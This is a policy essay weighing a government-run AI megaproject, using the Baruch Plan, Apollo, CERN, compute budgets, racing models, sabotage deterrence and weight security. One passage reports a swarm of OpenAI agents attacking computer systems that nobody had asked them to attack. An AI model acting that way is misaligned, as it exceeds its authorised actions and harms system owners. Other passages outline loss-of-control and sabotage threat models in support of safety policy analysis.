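After Hiroshima the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials were prepared to give them up to avoid an arms race. In March 1946 a group of advisers led by Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The advisers did not believe that inspections would be enough, so the authority would own and run every uranium mine and every plant that made bomb material. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, which the authority would fuel and inspect. Ownership would also make cheating easier to identify, because inspectors who found a bomb-material plant outside the authority's control would not have to work out what it was for.

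The advisers also planned for the arrangement's collapse. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would have all of them if governments seized the plants on their territory.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's main change was to add guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first, discuss enforcement afterwards, and keep the veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's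 plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Without Soviet agreement, the vote had no practical effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. Whichever side disclosed its secrets or disarmed first would be exposed if the other then withdrew, so any sequence of steps favoured one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet military secrets. Better diplomacy could not have removed either problem, and neither government was very keen on an agreement. Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks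 closely, though he may not have thought an agreement possible or desirable. Groves compared Soviet industry with an oxcart, and many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years.

The dispute over the veto mattered less than Baruch believed. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, with or without the Security Council.

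In 1946 the United States officially offered to give up the atomic bomb, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. That is encouraging for people who want a single global AI project. But the offer failed even though no other country had the bomb and making it required mines and enormous plants. Frontier AI already has several developers in more than one country. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI is harder to monitor, that private companies lead its development, and that knowledge of it is far more widespread. They also see some advantages today, since the great powers know more about each other than they did in 1946. One failure doesn't show that every later negotiation will fail, but an AI treaty would lack some of the conditions that favoured this one.

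### Which of the old reasons apply to AI?

The table compares the four projects with frontier AI on conditions that might explain why governments stepped in.

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Apollo | CERN | Warp Speed | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear end point | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
| No private market | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cost or risk too great for private firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Risk only | Not so far |
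| Control of a scarce input | Partly | No | No | No | Perhaps, through chips |

In all four cases, the cost or the risk was too great for private firms to carry alone. None of the other conditions holds every time, so none is strictly necessary, though the lack of a private market matters a great deal. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with American energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. The energy programmes cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 prices, more than either of the others, but people generally consider them less successful. One difference was that the government itself wanted the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas new energy technology had to attract private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported plants that industry found too risky, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. The energy programmes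 also had several goals, including commercial success and environmental protection, which sometimes conflicted.

AI resembles energy in both respects. A project that had to beat China and also be exceptionally careful would have conflicting goals. Because companies already sell AI, a government project would also have to compete with them, hire them or stop them, which Groves never had to do. The comparison is less discouraging for work that has no private customer, such as holding back a finished model for months of extra testing.

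DuPont and the vaccine makers had the necessary skills but would not take on the whole risk of failure. AI companies have so far been willing to take very large risks with their own and their investors' money. If that changed, a government could share the risk, as governments did with vaccines, without taking over the work.

Only the Manhattan Project depended on control of scarce inputs. It had such high priority that it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury when it ran short of copper for its magnets. Even so, two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned in 1944 that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials and that others might catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the first American test. A project needs this kind of control only if it is meant to be the only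 one. Chips are the obvious input to control in AI, but restricting them would not remove the models and knowledge that people already have. A 2023 essay published by the Indian think tank ORF similarly argued that companies and open-source developers had already spread AI widely, whereas governments had kept nuclear technology under tight control.

Skilled people are scarce too. Martin and Halina note in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that refugees from Europe had brought an unusual number of leading physicists to America, and that the war made it possible to put them all to work on one goal. AI researchers today work for competing companies, and a peacetime government would find it hard to move them to a single project.

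### Would anyone know when the project had finished?

Martin and Halina also argue that an AGI project would have no recognisable end point. Physicists had worked out the main principles of fission before the Manhattan Project began, so its task was difficult but well defined, and after the Trinity test everybody involved knew they had succeeded. Researchers do not agree on what would show that a machine was generally intelligent, just as they disagree about how to test intelligence in animals. AI has advanced a great deal since this essay appeared in about 2019, but people still define AGI in different ways.

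This could cause practical problems. A project's managers could keep asking for money by claiming that AGI was close, or declare success early to please a president. If a law gave the project special powers until AGI arrived, the managers would have an interest in saying it hadn't arrived.

But a project can work without a defined endpoint, as CERN has for seventy years. The Trinity test wasn't a clear endpoint either. It showed that the device worked, but the United States went on to build thousands more bombs and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Martin and Halina themselves doubt that the Manhattan Project was a success if one counts the arms race that followed.

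A government could also replace AGI with a milestone that is easier to measure. Laye suggests automated AI research, as defined at a forecasting workshop held by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The workshop's milestone, "AIR-10", is an AI system that can produce ten years of AI progress in one year.

The speed-up would still be difficult to measure. It is the time researchers would have needed without the system, divided by the time they took with it, and nobody can observe the first of these directly. If a laboratory made ten years' worth of progress in one year but also had far more chips than before, some of the gain would come from the chips. Evaluators could run a fairer test by giving similar teams the same tasks and computing power and letting only some of them use the system, but this might miss slow parts of research such as long training runs. As with the vaccines, somebody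 other than the developer should set the pass mark in advance and judge the result.

Automated AI research would be a strange place to end a project, though, because the most dangerous period might only be starting then. It makes more sense as a checkpoint, where the project would have to stop and get permission before training anything more capable.

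## Is private money too little for the task?

In all four historical projects, governments paid for something that private firms would not fund alone. AI could also come to need government money if each new generation of models costs more than investors will risk. The United States is far from that point, because companies already spend more on computing each year than Apollo would cost at its peak at the same share of today's economy. The case for public money is stronger in Europe, and strongest for work that brings a company little or no revenue.

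### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

The research group Epoch AI has estimated what a government could get for such a sum. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, start from the share of American GDP that earlier programmes took in their most expensive year. The Manhattan Project took 0.4%, which would be about $122 billion today, and NASA took 0.8% at the height of Apollo, which would be about $244 billion. They then suppose that the government spends the larger sum every year for three years and uses all the chips it has bought for one training run.

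| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on hardware | 80% of the $244 billion budget | $195 billion |
| Peak speed of the first year's chips | Each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second | 4.3 × 10^21 operations per second |
| Peak speed of all three years' chips | Each dollar buys 30% more every year | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Speed with less precise arithmetic | 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones double the speed | 3.4 × 10^22 |
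| Speed in practice | Chips reach 40% of their peak | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Size of the training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10^29 operations |

That is nearly 6,000 times the computing that Epoch attributes to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 300 times that of the largest training run known when Berg and Ho wrote. A budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project would buy half as much computing.

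Several assumptions are generous. A real laboratory uses many of its chips for experiments and for serving customers, so it could not use them all for one run. Berg and Ho point out that developers also have to test their methods at intermediate sizes first, which takes time however much money they have. The estimate leaves out the higher prices such a large buyer would probably face. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips.

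Berg and Ho checked the figure by projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies. On that trend, the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), enough for a training run of around 3 × 10^29 operations. The hardware would cost about $230 billion a year on average. But this projection is of purchases by private companies, so an Apollo-sized budget would only roughly match what they were already expected to spend.

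The government's main contribution would then be to pool the chips. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, and would probably bring larger training runs forward by about a year. The government could also help with electricity. The 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders for generating equipment priority. The power plants might cost only about $8 billion. These advantages come from the state's power to direct resources, and they don't show that private money has run out.

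### What companies are already spending

Private spending has since grown well beyond the Apollo figure. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (*Fortune*, 2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together the four could spend $740 billion in one year, slightly more than Berg and Ho's project would spend in three years ($732 billion). Each company alone plans to spend more than the Manhattan Project would have cost at the same share of today's economy.

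Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Aschenbrenner had expected Congress to approve trillions for AI, but so far the commitments have come from companies. The total is only a rough measure, because about $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years, and part of the rest is unrelated to data centres.

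Capital spending also overstates what goes into frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the world's about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google and Meta also had large shares, and Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's. Many of the remaining chips run existing models for customers, recommend videos or serve other businesses. A government project that gave up nearly all of these uses could therefore train a larger model than any company has, with a smaller budget than the company's.

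It is less clear that anybody needs a run of that size. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pre-training progress in December 2026 (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Berg and Ho's hypothetical run would be at least 1,200 times larger than those models' runs. The count includes training done after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

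A training run of 10^26 operations is cheap by government standards. Epoch AI converts operations into dollars by dividing them by a chip's working speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by the rental price. If an H100 works at 15–35% of its peak speed, the run takes 80–190 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $160–375 million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced by Willison (2025). These sums cover only the final run and exclude the failed attempts, experiments and salaries needed to reach it.

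Even so, Kaplan's figure weakens the funding argument. If a few hundred million dollars of computing can produce a model near the frontier, several developers can afford to train one, and rising costs are less likely to leave only one of them in business. The figure also casts doubt on whether a government could buy a long lead just by spending more. It would also need the companies' knowledge of how to train good models cheaply, which it would have to get by hiring their researchers or contracting with the companies.

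### Has the fall in AI shares changed this?

Investors became less confident in the autumn of 2026. On 30 October the Nasdaq index fell 2.9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to the spending plans and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. AI shares fell further in November.

A lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, but it makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive and may make lenders more cautious. This matters more than it did a few years ago because Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Their operations brought in less cash than they spent on buildings and equipment. Microsoft was the exception among the big spenders, with almost $183 billion in cash from operations in its latest financial year. Developers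 without a large older business to support them are probably more exposed. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) had already warned in May that the financial system was relying on AI spending that might never pay off.

Still, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would have to cut their combined spending plans by two-thirds to bring them down to the cost of an Apollo-sized project. A crash could also make computing cheaper, since companies with too many chips would rent them out for less.

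If private funding did run out, the case for a government project would depend on why. Investors might leave because AI was earning less than they had hoped. The government would then have to explain why it should buy what customers did not want. People who think companies are moving too fast might even welcome slower development. The case would be much stronger if American developers could no longer pay for their next models while a hostile state continued to pay for its own. Even then, the government could lend to companies or order their services in advance, as it did with vaccines, so it would need a further reason to build the models itself.

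### Europe's shortage of capital

European supporters of a project point to Europe's weaker private sector. The Centre for Future Generations says that European AI has consistently lacked computing power, money and a concentration of skilled people. It cites Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which found that nobody had built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in the past fifty years. All six American companies worth more than €1 trillion began in that period.

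Public programmes have not filled the gap. When the Centre published its plan in early 2025, the EU capped computing spending at €400 million for each "AI factory", a shared supercomputer for researchers and start-ups. That would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000.

The Centre wants €30–35 billion for the first three years of its institute, the "CERN for AI". That is about a quarter of what Meta alone may spend in 2026. The EU, member countries and selected companies would provide most of the money, and the institute would earn some by licensing technology and renting out computing power. It would study how to understand and verify AI models, turn the most promising methods into advanced systems, and work on applications and chips.

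The institute would have two tracks. In the first, programme directors would fund teams in universities and companies, much as the US defence research agency DARPA does. In the second, the institute's own staff would work side by side on anything that needed secrecy or very quick exchange of ideas. Member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of their representatives. Two independent expert boards would check whether the work still served the institute's mission and how the institute scaled up and released its systems. The founding members would come from the EU and the European Economic Area, and from trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

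For its legal form, the Centre recommends a Joint Undertaking, a body that Article 187 of one of the EU's founding treaties lets it create to run a research programme together with countries and companies. This form would avoid the years that a new international treaty might take, and the Centre believes it would leave the institute free enough to operate like a start-up. (Brundage's "CERN for AI", which would merge the existing frontier developers, is a different idea and would not start from a shortage of capital.)

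The institute's €35 billion budget looks less hopeless against Kaplan's figures than in a comparison with Amazon. It could pay for dozens of training runs of 10^26 operations. The Centre itself argued that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with modest resources, had shown that the richest laboratory does not always win. But if money is no longer the main obstacle, raising €35 billion would not be enough, because the institute would still have to attract people who know how to use the money.

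The shortage of capital shows that private investors are unlikely to build a European rival to the largest American companies, but not whether Europe needs one. The best reason to build one is that a foreign government or company could restrict access to models that European hospitals, armies and power grids had come to rely on. Europe might reduce that risk more cheaply by using several suppliers or supporting private European developers. A model two generations behind might also be good enough for many essential services, so an institute could be useful as insurance even if it never reached the frontier. But the Centre also wants the institute to improve competitiveness from the first day and to be capable of pushing the frontier later, and work on one aim could take chips from the other.

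### What the European Commission is building instead

The European Commission has adopted the name more than the design. Its AI gigafactories would provide computing power. Its programme for AI in science includes the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that began as a pilot in November 2025 and brings together computing power, data, funding and training for scientists in different places. RAISE may well help a biologist who needs a large model to study proteins, but it is not meant to develop frontier models, so it doesn't address the Centre's argument.

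In Science|Business, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the confederation of European AI laboratories formerly known as CLAIRE, accuse the European Commission of taking over a popular idea and changing its meaning. They describe the AI for Science programme as largely a bundle of calls for research proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. CERN, by contrast, has a treaty that guarantees its independence and long-term funding. It is concentrated in one place, and visiting scientists return home with new skills. It takes only public money so that private interests can't influence its decisions.

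The criticism is right that a virtual institute lacks CERN's concentration of people and machines, but it is less convincing as proof that only a copy of CERN would work. A treaty protects an institution from changes of government but also makes the institution harder to reform. This matters because AI changes much faster than the design of a particle accelerator. The Centre's plan would fail two of Hoos and Irgens' tests, because it would use EU law instead of its own treaty and would accept money from companies.

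### Work that nobody can sell

Even where money is plentiful, companies have little reason to pay for work that mostly benefits others. Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be kept from using. If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every other laboratory can adopt it, and even people who have never used AI are safer.

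Suppose such a method would cost $200 million to develop and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm. A company that would bear only 5% of that harm would save $100 million by developing the method, so it would lose $100 million overall. Five such companies would save $500 million between them, so they would all gain by splitting the cost equally, but each would do better still if the other four paid. The figures are invented, but the problem is general, and it gets worse for very large disasters because a company can't lose more than everything it has, however much damage it does.

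Companies pay for some safety research because customers want models that follow instructions and scandals are expensive. Outsiders have difficulty measuring how much they pay. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds a clear downward trend in safety's share of Anthropic's published research, though it notes that the company may just be publishing more about its products. The amount of safety research could also be growing even as its share falls. Better figures would have to come from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company allocates its computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

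Security spending has a similar gap. A company loses sales if someone steals its model weights, so it will pay for locks, guards and careful software. But if the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. The company therefore has reason to stop spending on security well before the public would want it to.

These are good reasons for governments to spend money, but they don't require governments to build frontier models. A government could pay for safety research through grants and prizes, or require developers to set aside a share of their computing power for it. It could also set up a public laboratory that trains models solely to study how they fail. A training run of 10^26 operations costs a few hundred million dollars, so such a laboratory could train fairly advanced models for far less than the cost of an Apollo-sized project. It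 would also depend less on companies for access to their models.

Delay is harder to fund this way. A company that holds back a finished model for six months of extra tests bears the whole cost in lost sales, while everyone shares the benefit. Its competitors may also take its customers. A grant could cover the lost sales, but it would not stop the competitors from catching up.

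## Would a single project reduce racing?

A single project would have no domestic rivals, so it could hold back a model for extra tests without losing customers to them. But foreign rivals would remain, and they might speed up in response. The overall effect on racing depends mostly on what China would do.

### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

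A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose *n* teams compete and nobody knows how capable any of them is. A team that reduces its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the reduction only makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity therefore lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because capability then matters more in the race and a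 team gains relatively little by reducing safety.

The table uses the paper's formulas with μ = 2, which means the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster: two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
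| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks than a team that knows nothing. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the leader is less careful when its lead is narrow.

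More teams usually increase the danger. The one exception is that extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

The formulas apply only to races between two or more teams, so they can describe a merger of four Western developers that leaves one Chinese rival, but not a world with a single project. If everyone's capability is public and *e* stays at 1, the merger lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. But two superpowers may be more bitter rivals than companies in the same country, so the merger could also raise *e*. If *e* rose from 0.5 to 1, the risk would fall only from 45% to 42%.

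These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, taking more safety precautions always slows a team down, and only the winner's AI matters. The model also has no regulators, no customers who prefer reliable products, and no way for one team to use another's safety research.

### What happens to rivalry within the West

In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and good regulation might already have slowed the companies.

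The merger would also end some useful competition. Rival companies examine each other's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products where customers can tell the difference. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The European Union's top antitrust official also believes competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

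Amodei has an interest in this account because it justifies his company's decision to compete at the frontier. He also admits that commercial competition can reduce safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies now had to slow down. He would not need to ask for this if competition on safety were enough by itself.

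A project could replace some of the lost scrutiny by giving outside evaluators access to its models, but the fear of losing customers and staff to a more careful rival would be harder to replace.

### The lead over China

Speeding up American development could reduce racing with China. A larger lead would let the United States slow down later, when AI first becomes dangerous enough to need months of extra work.

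Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States is 20 months from a dangerous threshold, such as fully automated AI research, and China is 26 months away. The American government then pools the companies' chips and researchers, which cuts the American time by a fifth.

| | United States arrives | China arrives | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | Month 20 | Month 26 | 6 months |
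| Only the United States pools | Month 16 | Month 26 | 10 months |
| Both pool and cut their time by a fifth | Month 16 | Month 20.8 | 4.8 months |

If China does not respond, the American lead grows by four months. If China cuts its time by the same fraction as the United States, the original lead shrinks by that fraction too. Even a smaller cut of about 15%, with China arriving in month 22, would bring the lead back to six months.

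The date China reaches the threshold matters as well as the length of the lead. If China does not respond to a project, the United States could wait at the threshold until month 26 with or without one, but the project would give it ten months to study the dangerous model instead of six. The extra four months would help if safety research needs capable models. Amodei compares a slowdown in 2023 with trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that matter now. But if China also pools, the United States could wait only until month 20.8, and everyone would have about five months less to prepare.

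Pooling might also save less than a fifth of the time. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and that China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Theft of the model weights could also erase much of the lead. And a government that had set up the project to beat China might find it politically hard to stop, even with a large lead. They conclude that nobody can say whether centralisation would increase or decrease racing between the two countries. It could decrease racing if China lacked the chips to respond.

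How much a few extra months would help depends on how long the safety work takes and how large the lead already is. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so an agreement with China is probably required. If Lifland is right, a project that added four months to the lead would not come close to solving the problem. If a few months of testing would be enough, the existing lead might already allow for it, as long as the American companies stopped racing one another.

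### Would a rival attack the project?

A long lead may also frighten the country that is behind. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions usually used to justify a race make racing a mistake. These assumptions are that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If so, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might prefer a limited attack on data centres to waiting for the project to succeed.

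Better security doesn't remove this danger. If China can steal the project's research, it can keep up and the lead disappears, but if it can't, it has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. If China did not understand, it would not be racing, so the United States would not need to race either. Hiding the project would be very difficult, because its data centres, electricity use and staff would reveal it. If China expected to win, the race would have to be close, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

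They add that AI would give such a large military advantage only if it improved very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Losing control is also most likely if AI improves suddenly, because safety methods that work on one model may fail on a much more capable one a few weeks later. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge might become powerful enough to overrule American democracy, which many supporters of a race want to protect.

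Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the other country holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth. This is why they think an agreement could survive with imperfect monitoring.

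The conclusion depends heavily on setting the payoff for racing alone at 2. If that payoff were 9, a country would hold back only if *p* were above one-half. If it were 10 or more, racing would always be at least as good, and the countries would no longer face a trust dilemma. A government that was confident of controlling superintelligence might choose a number that high. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a country that cares only about survival builds superintelligence, because it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it does and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't, which it considers equally bad. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous it would be to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

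In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) centre their national security strategy for AI on the threat of sabotage. Any country that tries to gain a monopoly on advanced AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, whether they fear that it will succeed or that it will lose control of the AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could begin with spying and secret sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or bribing an insider, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and finally to missiles. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still get in.

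Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the US-China Commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project. They argue that satellites could easily spot a desert compound full of AI chips, and they do not believe China would wait passively to take orders from the United States. They would prefer the great powers to make their threats clear, allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and build data centres far from cities. They expect the resulting stalemate to delay superintelligence.

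*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while, but that it is implausible that it would stop AI progress permanently. Deterrence also risks military escalation. If projects became resistant to hacking, countries could threaten each other only with missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

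Deterrence also requires both sides to recognise a bid for monopoly in time. Companies have been automating AI research gradually, while serving ordinary customers from many of the same data centres, so it is hard to say when a rival should act. A single government project with an announced aim would be a clearer target. But China would have just as much reason to fear a private company about to gain a decisive advantage. The argument therefore counts against any attempt to dominate, whether by a government or a company.

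Supporters of a project can reply that the race need not be close, and that a country with a large lead could pause at the threshold to make its system safe. This answers the worry about losing control well, but it increases the danger of attack, because a larger lead gives a rival more to fear. The project could promise to stop at the threshold and let foreign inspectors check, but China would have to believe that the project would keep its promise once it was far ahead.

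Another reply is that allies could pool their resources. South Korea and Taiwan make advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, so an alliance could lengthen its lead by slowing its rivals as well as by speeding itself up. In the invented example, delaying China from month 26 to month 30 also produces a ten-month lead, and gives everyone four more months to prepare. The allies could cause this delay through joint export controls, without having to build a model together, though China might resent this too.

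### Could companies slow down without a project?

Amodei's September proposal was meant to reduce racing while leaving the companies separate. He was partly reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

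Given Armstrong and colleagues' findings about information, evaluators could be especially useful because they could confirm that a company was keeping its safety promises without telling its rivals how close they were to catching up.

However, an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reported the case for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them,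 and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, partly supports Altman. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that the law already gives companies several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is probably much easier to defend than agreeing on a maximum speed of progress, but the speed limit would do most to reduce racing.

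The companies have found little support in Washington for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration suspected that they wanted the broad exemption to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

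A slowdown would suit whichever company was ahead, so it is reasonable to suspect the motives of a company that proposes one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Karpf agrees that the race is harmful but doubts that the industry should police itself. A government could meet both concerns by setting limits for every developer, so that the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

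The antitrust dispute is therefore a weak argument for a project, because a law that allowed limited safety agreements, or set the same limits for everyone, would change much less than a law that merged the companies. A project would be more reliable in one respect, because it would have no domestic rivals, while a company could abandon a voluntary agreement if it suspected its rivals of cheating.

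## Can model weights be protected without a state project?

A government can help protect a model's weights without building the model itself. A country can lose much of its lead overnight if someone steals the weights, and people who want a state project often argue that only a government could prevent this. The leading American companies can't yet reliably keep out the best state hackers, and they will probably need government help to do so.

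### What a thief would gain

A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words) for running a model. The thief also needs to know how the parts of the model fit together, but may be able to work this out from the weights.

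Stealing a model's weights makes misuse easier because the developer loses control of the model. While the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts. It can't do either with a stolen copy, and it can't get the copy back.

Theft also shortens the lead. If China were six months behind, stealing the best American weights would immediately give it a model that would otherwise take it six months to build. It would still need chips to run many copies, and it would not automatically know how to build the next model, though a stolen model that could do AI research might help it work that out.

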